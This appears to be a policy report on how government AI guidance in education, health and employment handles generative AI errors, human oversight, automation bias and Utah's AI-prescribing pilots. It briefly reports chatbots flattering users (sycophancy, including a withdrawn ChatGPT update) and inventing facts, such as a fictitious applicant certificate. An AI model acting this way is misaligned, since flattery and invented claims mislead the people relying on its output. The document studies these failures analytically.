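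These experts were judging work in their own field and had no other task, yet they missed nearly half of the largest errors. Rating a teaching video takes more judgment than checking a date, so workers may do better at checking simple facts. But the department seems too confident in workers' own knowledge when it comes to judgments about people.

### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a manager at a furniture wholesaler has 120 applications for a warehouse supervisor job. The manager pastes the résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the ten best people to interview. The chatbot returns ten names with a reason for each, but one reason mentions a safety certificate the applicant doesn't have.

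Now suppose that four applicants would make the list every time, and that 12 others each have an even chance of getting one of the remaining six places. If the manager ran the same request again, about three of the ten names would change on average. The manager has run it only once, so nothing in the list shows that some of the names could have been different.

| What needs checking | 2024 principles | 2026 framework |
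|---|---|---|
| How often the chatbot misjudges applicants | Developer, through published error rates; employer, through independent audits | Nobody |
| Whether it disadvantages a protected group | Developer and employer, before and during use | Nobody |
| Whether the certificate exists | Manager, as part of human oversight | Manager |
| Whether a second run gives the same names | Developer, if reliability testing includes repeated runs | Nobody, though the manager learns that outputs can vary |
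| Whether a rejected applicant has a good complaint | Employer, through an appeal | Nobody |

Under the 2024 principles, the employer should have approved this use of AI, trained the manager and told applicants about it beforehand. An applicant who didn't get an interview could then ask why and appeal. These duties fit specialist hiring software better than a general chatbot, whose developer may never have tested it for hiring warehouse supervisors. If the manager used a personal account without telling anyone, the employer might not know to audit it.

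Under the 2026 framework, the manager is like any other worker using AI. They should compare the chatbot's reasons with the résumés, follow company policy, and avoid pasting confidential information into the wrong tool. If they check the list carefully, they will catch the false certificate. The manager remains responsible for the decision, while the applicants have no part in the process and no reason to know that a chatbot was involved. The framework doesn't mention that the company must still obey discrimination law.

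Carefully checking the ten names would also miss any good applicants among the other 110, which is the more serious problem. Reading every résumé for two minutes would take four hours, and the manager wanted to avoid that work.

A quicker check would use the variation that the framework describes. The manager could run the request five times and read the résumé of everyone who appears on any list. In this example that would be about 16 people, including nearly all the borderline applicants. It wouldn't help applicants whom the chatbot underrates every time. If five of the remaining 104 applicants were in that group, reading ten of the 104 résumés at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. The employer would therefore still need the audits and appeals that the department recommended in 2024.

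## Whether people can do the checking that guidance assigns to them

All five bodies rely on a person to catch some AI errors. A teacher reads a worksheet, a GP approves a note, and a manager compares a chatbot's reasons with the résumés. Even FDA, which may ask for extensive testing before sale, doesn't review some software if a doctor can check the basis for the software's advice.

The person doing the checking needs:

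- Knowledge: They know the subject well enough to see that something is wrong.
- Time: They can read the output properly, which for an AI scribe's note may use up much of the time saved.
- Access to the truth: They have something to compare the output with, such as a recording of the consultation.
- Attention: They actually look for errors, including at the end of a long day.
- Authority: They can reject the output without asking permission or missing a target.

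If a reviewer had an independent 90% chance of having each of these five when an error came up, they would have all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Employers can supply most of them by training staff, cutting workloads and keeping records. Attention is harder to supply, because automation bias affects even people who have the other four.

### Automation bias in trained doctors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that it can cause errors of omission or commission. A doctor makes an error of omission by overlooking a drug interaction because the software gave no alert, and an error of commission by prescribing a drug the software recommends although the patient's record lists an allergy to it.

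Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who should have been well prepared, since they had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

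Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average across all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with flawed recommendations, scores on those fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was presumably larger still.

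The trial's main limitation is that it compared wrong advice with correct advice instead of with no advice, so some of the gap comes from losing good help. Wrong advice also seems to do harm itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

Radiologists, including very experienced ones, have also followed wrong advice when they could see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI product suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to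 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

In these simulations, nobody's health depended on the answers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot from those of doctors who didn't. The paper takes this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, though, and if its assessments were mostly right, a doctor who copied one would write much the same note as a doctor who thought the case through.

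### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients and pupils use some AI products directly, and they usually know less than the professionals the guidance relies on. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems they might face at home. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a response on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use.

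When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. People without an assigned chatbot, who mostly searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge, were better than the chatbot users at naming a condition and about as good at choosing what to do.

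Some of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. But the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, so participants who saw a right answer must have left it out about half the time.

The study also measured how well participants separated good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have averaged 34%, so participants' own judgment added very little.

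In one case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. That would help when users send incomplete messages, but it would not necessarily help them choose among the model's suggestions. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to real people's. A supplier that tests a health chatbot or an AI tutor only on simulated users could therefore badly overestimate how well it will work.

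### When a reviewer makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using standard deviations to put different tasks on a common scale. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

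People and AI working together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe makes the pattern easy to see. The same AI accuracy, 73%, gave opposite results on two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
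| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones were poor judges of when the AI was wrong, so they too often overruled it when it was right.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An October 2026 follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits. Even so, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from just 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI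 by itself.

According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an earlier randomized study found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

This is a problem for guidance that relies on human review, because as models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. Agencies may still have reason to keep the reviewer. The averages treat a trivial mistake and a fatal one the same if the experiment scored them the same, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent the worst outcomes. It would be better to give people the parts of a task they do best. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although other features of those experiments may explain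 the difference. For example, a doctor might enter every dose by hand and leave the rest of the note to the scribe.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose a product generates 1,000 outputs, 30 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. The supplier then improves the product so that only five are wrong, but reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only 40%. The table also assumes that each output takes two minutes to review.

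| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 21 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 9 | 3 |
| Review time per error caught | 1.6 hours | 16.7 hours |

The improved product is still safer, but human review stops only two errors, compared with 21 before the improvement. An agency that still described review as the main safeguard would be crediting it with safety that came from the supplier's improvement.

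Reviewers have understandable reasons to check less carefully. A clerk who checked 20 outputs a day would find an error about once every five weeks after the improvement. On nearly every other day, skimming would save time and do no visible harm. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a related effect in an experiment modeled on airport baggage screening. People missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

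Green draws on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation can leave the human overseer with "an impossible task". Organizations adopt a system because it performs better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The staff also get less practice at doing the work themselves, so their skills may decline.

The fall from 70% to 40% is hypothetical, and none of the medical experiments above varied how often the AI was wrong. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases and Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the later mammograms, far more than people would tolerate in a good product. If people are less vigilant when errors are rare, real reviewers may do even worse than those doctors. An employer could test its reviewers by mixing a few known errors into the outputs they check, counting how many they catch, and removing any they miss before anyone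 relies on them. This would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The US Labor Department later used both the restriction on solely automated decisions and the call for meaningful human involvement in its 2024 principles.

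Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An organization can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Giving people discretion helps only if they overrule the right outputs, and most studies find that they don't. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it, and the measures they usually suggest, such as explaining the algorithm to the reviewer, have a poor record.

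Green argues that human oversight can then make things worse by giving buyers a false sense of security. A school that wouldn't trust a marking tool to grade essays alone may still buy it on the promise that a teacher will check each grade. If the teacher misses a wrong grade, they are the obvious person to blame.

Green's clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the technology companies also blamed the people who had used the match. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

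The argument fits some uses of generative AI better than others. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when the decision is made. A teacher, by contrast, can look up the date of a treaty in seconds. Ranking job applicants or grading essays is closer to Green's cases, because there is no answer to look up. Green also cites a more encouraging evaluation, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of an algorithm's errors.

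Green wants agencies to justify a system in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they use it. A small school district could hardly do this for every product. But a supplier could give 30 teachers 50 AI-marked essays each, including ten with planted errors, and publish how many of the errors the teachers found. If they caught three in ten, schools would know not to rely on teachers to correct the tool.

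### Accountability, interfaces and training

The simplest defense of human oversight is that someone has to be responsible for a decision. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Courts have also punished lawyers for submitting citations that AI made up.

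Accountability helps the person who was harmed, but it hasn't stopped the errors. A public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026. Invented citations are among the easiest hallucinations to check, and lawyers have strong professional reasons to check them. The count doesn't measure how many lawyers did so successfully, but it shows that accountability alone isn't enough. Accountability probably works best on organizations that can fix the problem, as Air Canada could by changing its chatbot. An office worker can't change the chatbot their employer bought.

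Interfaces can make checking easier, but the most common measure, a general warning, does little. In a randomized trial with medical students, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues found better evidence for citing sources, which reduces reliance on wrong answers, presumably because people can check the sources quickly. Telling people where a system tends to fail also helped them find errors in three kinds of task. A notice that an AI scribe often confuses similar drug names should therefore help more than one saying that AI can be wrong.

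In one large experiment in the review, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Yet in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Both findings can be true. Suppose 90 of an assistant's 100 answers are right, and explanations raise the share of right answers that people accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 50% to 70%. People would then accept nine more right answers and two more wrong ones, so their average performance would improve even though they caught fewer errors.

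An experiment with 400 participants tested three ways to slow people down when they use AI advice: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left people to work out the answer for themselves. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

Training is worth having, but agencies shouldn't expect it to solve the problem. Green reports that it can reduce some aspects of automation bias without eliminating it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, automation bias was still large after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. By comparison, the US Labor Department's course for workers is a week of text messages.

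### Second readers and blind checks

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors will probably miss more than the 9% that would get past both if they caught errors independently. A convincing error is likely to fool both of them, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

When two radiologists read the same mammogram, hiding the AI's suggestion from one of them would probably prevent more errors than showing it to both. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 54.5% of mammograms wrongly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 17.7% otherwise. If their mistakes were independent, two radiologists who both saw a wrong suggestion would both be wrong about 30% of the time. If only one saw it, both would be wrong about 10% of the time. The true rates would be higher because some mammograms are hard for everyone, but the rate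 would still be lower when only one radiologist saw the suggestion.

Another version needs only one person, who makes a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. A teacher could grade ten essays before looking at the tool's grades for them. Doing this for every essay would use up the time the tool was supposed to save, so doing it for a sample makes more sense.

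### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

Utah is trying a system in which human review decreases as evidence builds. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos of their face and answer questions about their health. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI handles only treatments applied to the skin and that the company's clinicians handle other medications.

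For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Physicians then review prescriptions after the AI has issued them. KSL reports that this second stage covers about 500 more patients, while Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that it runs to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

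The stages give very different amounts of protection. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 200, the first 100 patients would have a 39% chance of including at least one such error. The next 400 would have an 87% chance, but by the time of the check, the prescription would already be with the pharmacy or the patient. If physicians later checked 20 patients a week, the sample would include such an error about once every ten weeks. Sampling can show whether a product is getting worse, but it protects very few individual patients.

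This seems a reasonable tradeoff for acne creams. The treatments are relatively low-risk, the company says it tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and patients have weekly check-ins. But 100 cases would be far too few for a drug whose helpful dose is close to a harmful one.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring and bars its terms of service from disclaiming liability for medical harm from the AI's output. This partly answers Green's worry about blame, since the company can't use those terms to pass the cost of an error to the patient.

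An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, was more controversial. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair reason at the time, but it didn't settle whether the pilot would be safe once physicians reviewed fewer renewals.

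The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the AI must demonstrate consistent safety before review becomes lighter. This is a better rule than easing review after a fixed number of patients, provided the state decides in advance what would count as a failure.

### When the human answer is wrong

The Utah officials invited the board to look at how often the AI and the physicians agreed. Agreement is easy to count, but it measures the AI's accuracy only if the physicians are right. Suppose the AI and a physician are each wrong in 5% of cases, independently, and never make the same mistake. They would disagree in nearly 10% of cases, and someone who treated the physician's answer as correct would think the AI was wrong almost twice as often as it is.

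Official answers can be wrong too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked a benchmark that companies widely used to compare language models and found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined. A model could lose points for giving the right answer.

Bean and colleagues reduced this risk by having three doctors revise each scenario until all three agreed on the right action. Four other doctors separately listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined the four lists. But a reasonable diagnosis that none of the four had listed would still count as wrong.

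In the renewal pilot, when the physician and the AI disagree, Utah has the case reviewed again and scored for risk, without assuming that the physician was right. But a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may accept a mistake. Nobody reviews that case again, because it counts as agreement. To find these errors, the state would need some physicians to decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

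## How far the guidance lags behind research, and why

All five bodies warn that AI can produce false output, but only England's Department for Education warns about sycophancy, and only the FDA covers errors that agents carry forward. The table covers everything a body has published on the subject, including withdrawn guidance and the FDA's discussion papers. A behavior counts as named even if a body only describes it in plain words.

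| Behavior | Department for Education | US Education Department | FDA | NHS England | US Labor Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Named with a cause | Named with a cause | Named with a cause | Named with a cause | Named |
| Run-to-run variation | Named | Absent | Named with a cause | Absent | Named with a cause |
| Sensitivity to wording and long conversations | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Named |
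| Sycophancy | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Change after a model update | Named | Named | Named with a cause | Named | Absent |
| Errors by agents | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |

The bodies name a behavior in 18 of the 30 cells and give a cause in seven. Several of the 18 depend on a generous reading. The US Education Department is counted as naming sensitivity because it called models "brittle" when the context changes, which is a broader fault than reacting badly to a reworded question. England's department is counted as naming variation because it asks that products "consistently perform as intended", though this is a requirement rather than a warning. NHS England warns of "incorrect information" but attributes it to difficult speech and misunderstood context. "Absent" is the least certain entry, since one overlooked sentence in a long document would change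 it.

The US Education Department's column would also have far fewer entries if only current guidance counted, because all three behaviors the department names come from the 2023 report and the 2024 toolkit, not from its 2025 letter.

### Who has to catch the errors

The next table uses the US Education Department's texts from 2023 and 2024 and the Labor Department's from 2026. Some of the FDA's entries are still proposals.

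| Duty | Department for Education | US Education Department | FDA | NHS England | US Labor Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Supplier | School district | Manufacturer | Supplier and health organization | Nobody |
| Check each output | Teacher, for their own materials | Teacher | Clinician, for exempt software | Clinician | Worker |
| Retest after an update | Supplier | School district | Manufacturer | Health organization | Nobody |
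| Monitor in use | Supplier and school | School district | Manufacturer | Health organization | Nobody |

Checking each output is the only duty that all five bodies assign. They all assign it to a person who sees one output at a time, and who therefore can't see how outputs vary between runs or how an update changes them.

The FDA may go furthest on monitoring. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers may need to monitor a device's underlying foundation model as well as their own part of the device.

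### Thirteen months or 48

A simple way to measure the lag is to count the months from the first widely cited paper on a behavior to an agency's first mention of it in guidance. For hallucination, the count starts with Ji and colleagues' February 2022 survey of the research, which Li and colleagues still cite.

| Body | First mention of false output | Months after February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | March 2023 | 13 |
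| US Education Department | May 2023 | 15 |
| FDA | November 2024 | 33 |
| NHS England | April 2025 at the earliest | 38 or more |
| US Labor Department | February 2026 | 48 |

NHS England's date is when it first issued guidance on AI scribes. The FDA's 33-month lag is also a minimum, because its 2024 briefing wasn't formally guidance.

Surprisingly, both education departments were well ahead of FDA, the most technical of the five agencies. The most likely reason is that schools needed advice at once, because pupils began using ChatGPT for homework within weeks of its release in November 2022. FDA had no such rush. As late as 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

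For sycophancy, the lag was 27 months, from the paper by Sharma and colleagues in October 2023 to England's standards in January 2026. The Department for Education didn't mention sycophancy in the January 2025 version of the standards. It came close in staff training that June, when it warned of "prompt bias", meaning that the wording of a question can lead a model toward one viewpoint. Its example was "Why do students struggle with maths?", which assumes that they do. Counting this warning would cut the lag to 20 months, but 27 seems fairer because a teacher who had learned to avoid loaded questions still wouldn't expect a chatbot to praise a poor lesson plan.

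The starting date is just as debatable. Perez and colleagues had already reported in December 2022 that larger models tend to repeat a user's own views back to them, and starting there would make England's lag 37 months. Maynez and colleagues described hallucination in AI-written summaries in 2020, and starting there would add 21 months to every figure in the table. A difference of a few months between two bodies therefore means little, but uncertainty about the dates is unlikely to explain the gap between 13 months and 48.

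### What the measure misses

Averaging only the completed lags would understate the delay, because it leaves out agencies that haven't mentioned the behavior at all. For sycophancy, the only completed lag is England's, at 27 months. The other four agencies had gone 38 months without mentioning it by December 2026, so the average for all five is at least 35.8 months.

The rule doesn't work for run-to-run variation because there is no paper to start from. Nobody discovered this variation, since models sample words at random by design.

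Guidance can even come before the research. The Department for Education asked for filters to work "throughout the duration of a conversation" in January 2025, four months before Laban and colleagues published their study of long conversations. The department was concerned with harmful content rather than the quality of answers, but it was still early. Companies had learned about the problem from their own products. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in February 2023 because long ones could confuse the model. An agency that talks to companies can sometimes learn about a fault before researchers measure it.

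The most serious problem is that an agency can use the right term but give an outdated explanation of the cause. In *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2025), a set of training videos for school staff, the Department for Education defined hallucination reasonably well. It then explained that a model's accuracy often depends on "the quality and completeness of the training data", and that a model lacks enough knowledge about the world and fills the gaps incorrectly.

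The department's example was a suggestion to add glue to pizza sauce, which Google's AI search summaries made famous in May 2024. The suggestion apparently came from an old joke on Reddit. Bad source material explains that error well, but not DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues showed why a model would invent such facts even if its training text contained no errors.

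The Department for Education revised the training eight months later. The new version, *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), added advice to have a specialist check material outside a teacher's own expertise, suggested uploading curriculum documents to improve the output, and cited a survey of 2,000 students. It kept the explanation of hallucination almost word for word. By the simple rule, the department's lag on hallucination had ended three years earlier.

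Another government had published part of the better explanation in July 2024. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI, described false output as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because these models predict the next word from statistical patterns.

### Ahead of the evidence

Some of the guidance matches the research well, such as the Labor Department's on varying outputs and England's on unjustified confidence. In the English training, a speaker from the nonprofit Common Sense Media feared that staff would stop checking a system because it usually "seems to do a good job". That concern is very close to researchers' findings about rare errors. In another module of the 2025 training, the department warned that people who treat AI as human may trust it too much and become complacent.

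The agencies are furthest behind on human review. England's education department tells school staff that there "always needs to be a human in the loop" because of AI's limitations. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people are poor at monitoring automated systems, and several of the five agencies mention automation bias themselves but still rely on human reviewers.

In a few places, the guidance goes beyond the evidence. The Labor Department promises that better results are "completely in your control", and England applies its rule about giving hints before answers to every age and subject.

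The English training also oversells one product. The department recommends Aila, a lesson-planning tool from Oak National Academy, a public body it funds. The department tells teachers they "can be confident" that the content follows curriculum principles and that they will spend less time reviewing it, but the same module instructs staff to check everything. The training includes no error rate for Aila. Connecting a model to the national curriculum probably makes its lessons more relevant, but the model can still invent facts.

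### The definition FDA borrowed from NIST

These differences come partly from how each body wrote its texts. FDA, a sector agency, sensibly took its definition of hallucination from NIST, a technical body. But the glossary in FDA's November 2024 briefing cites NIST's initial public draft, even though NIST had published the final text four months earlier.

FDA wrote that a system presents false content "to meet the programmed objective of fulfilling a user's prompt", while NIST wrote only "in response to prompts" in its final text. FDA's version makes hallucination sound like an attempt to satisfy the user, which is closer to sycophancy. FDA also dropped from its main text the useful detail that systems present false content confidently, though it kept this in the glossary.

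The final NIST definition includes output that diverges from the input or contradicts something the model wrote earlier. This definition would have fit FDA's own example of a consultation summary with an invented diagnosis. The patient might really have the condition, but the diagnosis would still be a hallucination under NIST's definition because neither the doctor nor the patient had mentioned it.

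For the cause, FDA turned to a conference paper from 2024, although NIST's final text had the simpler explanation of next-word prediction.

NIST prefers the term "confabulation" and notes an objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. FDA lists both terms in its glossary.

### Two rounds of review in England

England's Department for Education used a wider range of sources. According to its March 2026 slides, *Generative AI in Education*, the department prepared the first version in 2024 with a literature review, expert interviews and a ministerial roundtable with technology companies. It did more interviews and another literature review in mid-to-late 2025. More than 1,000 pupils also took part in discussions in schools.

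News may have done more than research to prompt the department's standard on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues' paper was already out when the department did its first literature review, but the 2025 version didn't mention sycophancy. Between the first and second reviews, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to ChatGPT. In its public change note, recorded by GovDiff (2026), the department attributed the new version to changes to the Online Safety Act and "emerging risks from generative AI". Chantler-Hicks reported that the education secretary also referred to "high profile cases". Measured from OpenAI's withdrawal, the department's lag was only nine months.

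Whom the department consulted may also have influenced which faults it noticed. Most of the new sections are about effects that pupils can describe, such as relying on a chatbot too much or feeling attached to one. Pupils can't easily discover that a marking tool would have given them a different grade on a second run, and the lines on consistency and on testing new versions are the same in both editions.

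Suppliers such as Teachmate, whose executives worked on the standards, could have helped with that, since they can see the results of thousands of runs. But they also have an interest in standards they can meet. There is no sign that they weakened the text, which became much stricter in 2026. Still, a department that relies on companies for technical knowledge should also ask people who don't sell the products.

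The staff training had different advisers. The Department for Education's *Module 1 transcript* describes surveys and roundtables with school and college staff. These staff would know whether the advice was practical in a classroom, but they would have had little reason to question the training's explanation of why models make things up.

### FDA's committee and public docket

FDA has been slower and more thorough. FDA's digital health committee first met in 2024 to discuss generative AI and met again in 2025 to discuss mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive. FDA's discussion paper followed in August 2026, 21 months after the first briefing. FDA opened a docket, a public file for comments, and invited manufacturers, clinicians, researchers and the public to answer any or all of the questions.

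Taking comments on the paper lets outsiders correct FDA before it issues guidance, but it also delays the guidance. A researcher could point out that the ten benchmark elements include no specific test for sycophancy, and FDA could add one. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would "inform the development of future guidance", so the comments won't help a hospital that is choosing a product now.

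England's method is faster because the department can revise a text without formal rulemaking. It updated its product standards after a year and its staff training after 11 months. FDA might do well to copy this for its glossary, since it shouldn't need 500 comments to replace a draft definition with the final one.

### An executive order and a closed office

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led to three of the American texts: NIST's guide to generative AI risks, the US Education Department's toolkit and the Labor Department's principles. The toolkit and the principles both appeared within a year of the order, and a department without AI specialists might otherwise have waited much longer.

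But guidance that depends on a president's order can disappear when the order is revoked. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Labor Department removed its principles soon afterward. FDA's briefing also relied on the order, using its definitions for six of the 23 entries in the glossary, including AI and generative AI. The revocation didn't make those definitions wrong, but it left nobody in charge of updating them.

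The Labor Department replaced its guidance with a new version that describes AI's errors better but leaves out the earlier advice on audits and appeals. It could have included both by revising the earlier guidance instead of starting again.

*The Ed. Dept. Axed Its Office of Ed Tech* (Langreo and Prothero, 2025) reported that the US Education Department had eliminated its education technology office in March 2025. The department thereby lost the people who would have revised its guidance. The office had only three career officials and a handful of fellows, and no power to regulate. But it had published a warning about false output 18 months before the FDA did, so a small team can keep up with research if that is its job.

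Opinions differ on how much the closure matters. John Bailey, who ran the office under President George W. Bush, told Langreo and Prothero that many other organizations now help school districts with AI, but he also thought the administration had missed an opportunity to use the office. Joseph South, who ran it under President Obama, said the office kept each state from having to study the same topics again. Kristina Ishmael, a former deputy director, had earlier supported more than 200 districts as Nebraska's education technology director, with no budget or staff.

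South and Ishmael make the stronger argument. Outside groups can write good advice, but a district with no specialist also has to work out which group to trust. The 2025 letter, published four months after the closure, contains far less on reliability than the toolkit, which supports their view.

Districts can still read the 2023 report and the 2024 toolkit, along with a guide for developers, through the State of Connecticut's *2025 US Department of Education Publication Archive* (2025), but the archived copies will not be updated to cover sycophancy.

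### Should guidance be general so that it lasts?

Agencies can defend some of these omissions by arguing that guidance should be general. AI changes every few months and official texts take much longer to write, so a detailed text may be wrong by the time a school reads it. The Department for Education took roughly this position in 2025, when it set outcomes and let suppliers choose the methods.

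The department's own record offers some support. Its 2023 warning about "unreliable information" has remained accurate as new models have come out, whereas FDA's more precise definition of a "locked" model already fits generative AI badly.

Readers can't easily act on a general statement. England's statement on consistent performance has lasted partly because nobody could show that a product had failed to meet it.

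Instructions about what people should do go out of date much more slowly than descriptions of a particular technology, even when they are specific. England's rule on confirming the safeguarding lead's contact details is one of the most precise in the standards, and it will probably outlast most of them because it doesn't depend on how the model works. The same is true of a request to repeat a test ten times and publish how many results changed.

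Agencies can therefore be specific about duties, and should put the technical details where they can easily change them. The Department for Education has begun to do something like this. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in visual examples for an online resource, made with the department, that will illustrate the standards. The examples can use imagined products and conversations, so the department could replace them without revising the standards. They would be more useful if some showed a product failing and gave the number of errors that made it fail.
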